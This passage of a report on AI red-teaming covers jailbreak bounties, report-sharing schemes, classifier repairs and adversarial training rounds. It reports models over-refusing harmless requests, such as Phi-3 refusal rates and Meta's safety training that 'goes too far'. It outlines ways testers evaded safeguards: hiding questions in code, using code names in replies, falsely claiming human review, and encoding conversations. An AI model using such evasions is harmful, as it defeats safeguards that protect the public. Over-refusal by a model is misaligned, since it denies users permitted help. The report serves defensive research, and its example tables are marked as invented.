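Confidentiality terms prevent some sharing. Anthropic's bounty for biological and similar weapons forbids participants to disclose even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that such terms make it unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. They are jailbreak researchers who want more freedom to publish, but the rules they quote support their point. Anthropic's newer programme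 for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 has looser terms. It pays nothing, but participants sign no confidentiality agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

Pooling working jailbreaks is also risky. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central database of unfixed flaws would attract thieves, so their system, FLARE-AI, doesn't store reports. A person fills in one form, with six required questions, and can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. This should save people a lot of work, but it leaves each recipient to keep its own records.

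Majumdar and colleagues proposed coordination centres that would sort reports by tag. Meta might subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency to anything that affects cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse with a larger role. It would grade each jailbreak, tell all the affected companies at once and give them a limited time to fix it before the finder could publish. It could also host shared data securely and publish statistics on how quickly companies repair flaws. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports of software flaws among companies since 1988.

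The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, already has an agreement under which its members exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked the members to publish how much they use the agreement, since outsiders can't tell.

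Shared records would be more useful if companies agreed on how serious each flaw was. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find it.

Ratings on this scale can go out of date. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, but today it would rate zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A shared record should therefore include the date of each rating, and someone has to review the old ones.

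For now, the most practical compromise is probably to share a description of the method and the affected versions with other developers, while keeping complete prompts and harmful outputs under tighter control. A second company would find it harder to build a test from the finding, but its testers could try to recreate the attack.

### Testing whether a pool's memory helps

OpenAI has published no figures on how much its returning red-teamers' knowledge improves later rounds. To measure this, a developer would need to separate the benefit of its written records from the benefit of having the same people return.

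After one round of testing, it could choose at random which testers to invite back for the next model. It would also recruit new testers in the same way as the first group. Half of each group would get the archive of old findings and failed attempts, and everyone would have the same hours and access to the model. The results might look like these invented ones, which count only flaws that were not already in the archive:

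| Average new flaws per tester | Without the archive | With the archive |
|---|---|---|
| **New testers** | 6 | 11 |
| **Returning testers** | 10 | 12 |

In this example, new testers with the archive do almost as well as returning testers with it, so the developer could rely on campaigns as long as it kept good records. If the archive had raised the newcomers' average only from six to seven, most of the useful knowledge would be unwritten, and the developer would have a much stronger reason to keep its testers.

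A developer that can't run this experiment could ask testers to note which earlier attack, if any, led to each new finding, and whether that attack was in the archive. It could also track how findings change when testers leave. If biology findings fall by half after a virologist resigns and recover only when the developer hires another, the archive did not adequately replace her expertise.

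## How findings change the model and its safeguards

A good archive shows a developer what is wrong with a model, but users benefit only when somebody repairs it. If staff reproduce the maths teacher's marking trick on the homework tutor and decide that the tutor's replies break a policy, they can choose among four kinds of repair.

A product fix changes the software around the model. If the tutor's classifier had never checked text that pupils paste in, an engineer might correct that in an afternoon. An enforcement change affects accounts. For example, the developer could warn pupils who ask for 40 marked equations in one evening. Retraining the classifier would teach it to recognise the trick, and new post-training data would teach the tutor itself to answer with a hint.

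| Repair | Time it takes | Risk to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| **Product fix** | One business day for CAISI's two flaws in ChatGPT agent | Usually small, unless the fix removes a feature |
| **Enforcement change** | No published figure | Wrongful warnings and bans |
| **Classifier retraining** | Often 1 to 10 days at Anthropic | The classifier blocks more harmless questions |
| **New post-training data** | Until the next training run is finished | The model refuses more, and may change in other ways |

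In Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty, one report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that its classifier had caught the harmful reply, but a software error then let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the tester. Retraining the classifier would have wasted time without fixing that error.

### Turning one example into a thousand

If the developer retrains the tutor's classifier only on the teacher's conversations, the classifier may learn to block "mark this pupil's work" but still miss "my friend got x = 4, is he right?" Developers therefore use a language model to write variations on a reported attack and train the classifier on those too.

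Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on six known kinds of jailbreak. Given one successful example of each, a language model summarised the trick and wrote similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts for each kind. The researchers then used these attacks, mixed with ordinary questions, to retrain a classifier that reads each prompt before the main model does. About 1.3% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 12% when they trained the classifier on repeated copies of the original examples instead.

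The method worked less well when attackers altered the trick, for example by switching to Morse code after the classifier had been trained on other ciphers. Retraining cut the success rate by 99.6% for the kinds of attack in the training data and by 93.6% for altered ones. The altered attacks therefore kept 6.4% of their original success rate, 16 times the 0.4% that remained for the familiar kinds.

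Peng and colleagues found that this repair barely increased refusals of harmless questions. But the harmless questions in the training data came from the same public collection as those in the test, so the increase would probably be larger with other users. When Anthropic tried the method on its own classifiers, the share of harmless advanced biology questions they blocked rose by 3.6 percentage points, which biology students would notice more than most people.

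Peng and colleagues also point out that a quick repair is of limited use if a single answer can do serious damage. It works better against misuse that requires weeks of help, because the developer has time to notice and respond.

### Patching or rebuilding

The UK institute's reports on biological misuse led OpenAI to fix problems in its product, policy enforcement and classifiers, but the company does not say how many reports led to each kind of fix.

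OpenAI used the institute's universal jailbreaks both to improve its monitoring system and to measure the improvement. Testing a system on the same attacks that guided its changes tends to overstate the improvement. The institute's next round of attacks was a fairer test because the testers could look for ways around OpenAI's latest changes.

Government testers got past Anthropic's early classifiers by falsely stating that a person had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched that flaw. The testers also found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic chose to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack rather than patch the one jailbreak.

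Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report had already provided for both responses. The company expected to adjust existing classifiers in days and to spend weeks or months building new defences when an attack revealed a fundamental weakness. The choice would depend on how widely people knew the jailbreak, how well it worked, what resources the repair would need and how much it would inconvenience legitimate users. Anthropic forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than 10–20% of days.

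In January 2026, Anthropic described a redesign that closely fits the institutes' findings, although it doesn't say that this was the restructuring it had announced. The older system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Attackers could get past the first by scattering a harmful question through computer code, and past the second by having the model use innocent code names in its reply. More training could only partly help, because the second classifier did not receive the prompt that explained the code names.

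Anthropic replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. This took about 50% more computing than the old system, so Anthropic added a first check that uses little computing and passes only suspicious conversations to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity.

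Bounty testers attacked each version. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Older pair of classifiers** | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| **Exchange classifier** | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
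| **With a cheap first check** | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| **Final version** | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The cost clearly fell, but the evidence on jailbreaks is weaker than one might expect from the number of attempts. At the older pair's rate, testers would have found about four high-risk jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, so finding only two could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is stronger evidence. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards along the way, so the comparison isn't exact.

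Successful jailbreaks can make the model's answers less accurate. When Anthropic tried two of them on difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A developer with several jailbreaks to fix should probably start with those that leave the model most capable.

### From a prototype to a usable classifier

The prototype that survived Anthropic's first bounty refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's public website, which was too much for a commercial product. Anthropic trains these classifiers from a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted content that a language model uses to generate examples. To reduce wrong refusals, Anthropic greatly expanded the list of permitted content and adjusted the score thresholds at which the classifiers block a conversation. It also used a smaller model and more variations on each training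 example.

Using the same constitution as the prototype, the revised classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The prototype let through about 0.5% of a sample of the bounty's attacks, and the revised classifiers let through fewer. But participants had not designed those attacks for the revised version, and Anthropic acknowledges that these results may not be fully representative.

Anthropic trained another version to block information about chemical weapons. It stopped more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Some of these attempts used methods that Anthropic had kept out of the training data. The version also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. But in February 2025, members of the public found a universal jailbreak for a similar system in less than a week.

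The bounty seems to have contributed less to the revision than one might expect. Most of the changes dealt with wrong refusals and cost, which Anthropic could measure without testers. The testers did provide evidence that the basic design was strong enough to be worth making practical.

### What repeated rounds have achieved

Researchers were studying cycles of attack and retraining before chatbots became popular. An early example was *Adversarial NLI* (2019), in which people wrote sentences to fool a language model over three rounds. The paper left a detailed comparison of the costs of this data and ordinary data to later research.

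*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to 20 rounds. The model had to judge whether a sentence followed from a paragraph. One group of workers wrote sentences without seeing a model, another tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences a round about the same ten paragraphs.

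Training on sentences written to attack a model that was retrained between rounds produced 26% fewer errors than training on sentences written without a model. The advantage over sentences written to attack an unchanging model was smaller but still statistically significant. When the researchers trained a newer model on each set of sentences, its accuracy was 83.1% with the set written without a model, 84.6% with the unchanging model's set and 85.8% with the retrained model's set. For the newer model, retraining between rounds gave about 8% fewer errors than leaving the attacked model unchanged.

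Training on ordinary sentences worked best for the first four rounds, and each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. None of the data clearly improved results on tests that used other texts. If jailbreaks behave similarly, a campaign with two or three rounds of retraining might stop before the benefits of adversarial data appear. But judging sentences about ten paragraphs is very different from resisting jailbreaks, and the study did not compare returning workers with new ones.

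Meta used a similar cycle for its Llama 2 chat models, with more than 350 testers from inside and outside the company. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the number of prompts that produced a forbidden reply fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour for the smallest model. On average, each new version resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises.

The rounds changed how the model failed as well as how often. Early versions produced harmful content without comment. Slightly later versions called the request inappropriate but fulfilled it anyway. The latest versions had stopped doing this. Meta does not report how many rounds this took or whether the same people tested each version, so some of the fall in failures could be due to testers getting tired. It admits that its safety training sometimes "goes too far" and makes the model overly cautious.

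Microsoft used what it called a "break-fix" cycle for the safety training of its small Phi-3 models. Staff collected safety data, trained the model, ran benchmarks and gave promising versions of it to an internal red team, whose findings guided the next batch of data. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) reports that after several rounds the models produced 75% less harmful content on average. Microsoft measured this with prompts its red team had used, and didn't say whether those prompts were also in the training data.

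The finished models also refused many harmless requests. On a public test with 250 harmless prompts, Phi-3-small refused 26.4% and Phi-3-medium 12.4%, while a Llama 3 model refused 2.4%. Llama 3 also refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium did. Microsoft describes Llama 3 as slightly better than Phi-3-medium, which seems to understate the difference. Without scores from before the cycle, it is unclear how many of these refusals the cycle caused.

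Developers now have a much larger supply of new attacks. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that automated red teaming of Google's Gemini models produced thousands of informative examples an hour in each area it covered. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for ways to hijack the AI agent in the company's web browser. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying it concentrates training on "the attacks where the target agents currently fail". Even so, OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, according to Fortune (2025).

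The human tests in *IH-Challenge* provide stronger evidence that such training can help against people who adapt. After OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to give priority to the right instructions when they conflict, testers succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%, even though they made an average of 52 attempts per task instead of 33. When the same model also checked the output, their success rate fell to 7.1%. The tasks were of the same types as those in the training dataset, so the improvement could be smaller on unfamiliar types.

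A model can also pass ordinary safety tests by learning only to open every risky reply with a stock refusal. An attacker who gets it past that opening may still get a harmful answer. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes training a model to recover from harmful openings that it produces itself under attack, so the training examples change as the model does.

### When a model learns its testers' style

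*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) points out that researchers often train a model against one kind of attack and then test it on a narrow set of attacks. The paper is about models that rate text, but its criticism applies to language models generally. A standing pool can cause a similar problem. If the same ten people supply the attacks for training and testing, the model may learn to resist only their attacks.

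This is a form of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) found it in three datasets of questions and sentences written by paid workers. A model could often recognise the most productive writers from their text alone. In one dataset, accuracy dropped by up to 23 percentage points when the test questions came from writers who were not in the training data.

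The researchers tested whether the new writers' questions were simply harder. For each of the most productive writers in turn, they removed that person's work from the training data and then put a small part of it back. In two of the collections, accuracy on the rest of that person's questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so the questions had not been especially hard. The third collection had 380 writers and showed little of this effect, which suggests that a large and varied pool is safer than a small one. The models were much weaker than today's, so the size of the effect may be different now.

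A developer can look for the same problem by holding back some of its findings. In an invented example, the homework tutor's regular testers have found 100 attacks that work. The developer trains the tutor on 70 and keeps the other 30 out of the training data. It also hires testers from outside the pool, who find 50 attacks that work on the old version. After retraining, staff run all 150 again:

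| Attacks | Number | Still work after retraining | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Regular testers' attacks, used in training** | 70 | 2 | 3% |
| **Regular testers' attacks, held out** | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| **Outside testers' attacks** | 50 | 25 | 50% |

All three rates were 100% before the repair. A developer that looked only at the top row would think it had almost solved the problem. The rise to 20% suggests that the tutor partly memorised particular attacks, and the rise to 50% suggests that it learned the regulars' style. The 20% rate comes from only 30 held-out attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 37%.

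The outsiders might also have found harder attacks. To test this, the developer can use Geva and colleagues' check by adding ten of the outsiders' attacks to the training data. If the tutor then resists most of the other 40, it had only lacked examples of that style.

When staff choose which attacks to hold out, they should keep all versions of a trick in the same group. The teacher's marking trick works on both fractions and geometry, so putting one version in each group would make the held-out test too easy. Staff should also run a few hundred harmless requests, because a tutor that refuses to mark any homework would score a perfect 0% in every row of the table.

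In one comparison of classifiers, Anthropic used about 7,000 conversations from testers whose work had never been used in training, and its best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. This test was stricter than its earlier one, which split attacks by date and might have had the same testers in both the training and test sets.

Attacks by new people are an even stricter test. After Anthropic added the low-compute first check to its exchange classifier, experts outside the bounty found a universal jailbreak that answered every question, though nobody in the bounty did. The experts needed a lot of effort and automated tools, so skill and equipment may explain their success better than a new style of attack. Either way, a developer that relied on its usual testers would have overestimated how well the system resists attack.

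### Fitting tests around a training run

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 30 June, stops adding post-training data on 31 May, and finalizes the classifiers on 20 June. A campaign from 8 to 19 June can still improve the classifiers and product settings, but fixing any flaw that requires retraining the model will mean delaying the launch or waiting for the next version. If the developer moves the campaign to early May, the findings can change the model, but nobody will have tested the finished product.

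A standing pool that reports every week avoids some of this difficulty. Developers use its May findings to update the model and its June findings to update the classifiers, and the testers can attack each repair. Weekly reports suit classifiers particularly well because developers can retrain them quickly. They do little to speed up post-training, since a flaw reported on 1 June misses the same deadline whether a standing pool or a one-time campaign finds it.

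Splitting the campaign in two would give a developer much of the benefit of a standing pool. The testers could work for a week in early May and return for a week in late June to attack the repairs. If the developer allows a few days between the second week and the launch, it can still fix product settings.

Frequent reports can also encourage staff to patch each flaw as it arrives. If five encoded jailbreaks come in over five weeks, the developer may retrain its classifier five times and block a few more harmless questions each time. Someone who sees all five together is more likely to notice that the classifier needs to read the prompt alongside the reply. A pool's managers could spot such patterns by reviewing each month's findings together, while still fixing dangerous flaws immediately.

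A pool can still keep its testers' results comparable by working in rounds and changing the system only between them. Anthropic did this in its public challenge of February 2025, saving the findings for later versions of the classifiers.

### Measuring repair per hour of testing

Developers publish how many flaws testers find more often than how much safer the repairs make a model. To compare a campaign with a pool, a developer could start with three copies of one model and spend 600 hours testing each:

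- **Campaign:** 20 people test for 30 hours each over two weeks, and the developer retrains the model once.
- **Standing pool:** 20 people test for five hours each in every one of six rounds, and the developer retrains the model after each round.
- **Changing testers:** The schedule is the same as the pool's, but 20 new people test in each round.

A pool differs from a campaign both in keeping its testers and in allowing more rounds of repair. Without the third copy, the developer could not tell which difference mattered.

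Afterwards, the developer would adjust the three repaired copies so that they refused the same share of harmless requests. A separate group of testers would then attack the original model and all three copies without knowing which was which. Suppose this group succeeds on 40% of tasks with the original, 28% after the campaign, 22% after the pool's work and 18% after the changing testers' work. Every 100 hours of testing would then have reduced the success rate by 2 points in the campaign, 3 in the pool and about 3.7 with changing testers. In that case, the developer should retrain often but would have no reason to keep the same people.

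Six rounds may not be enough, since in Wallace and colleagues' 20-round study, ordinary data still gave better results after the fourth round. The developer should also count the hours its staff spend reproducing reports and retraining the model, which will be greater for six rounds than for one.
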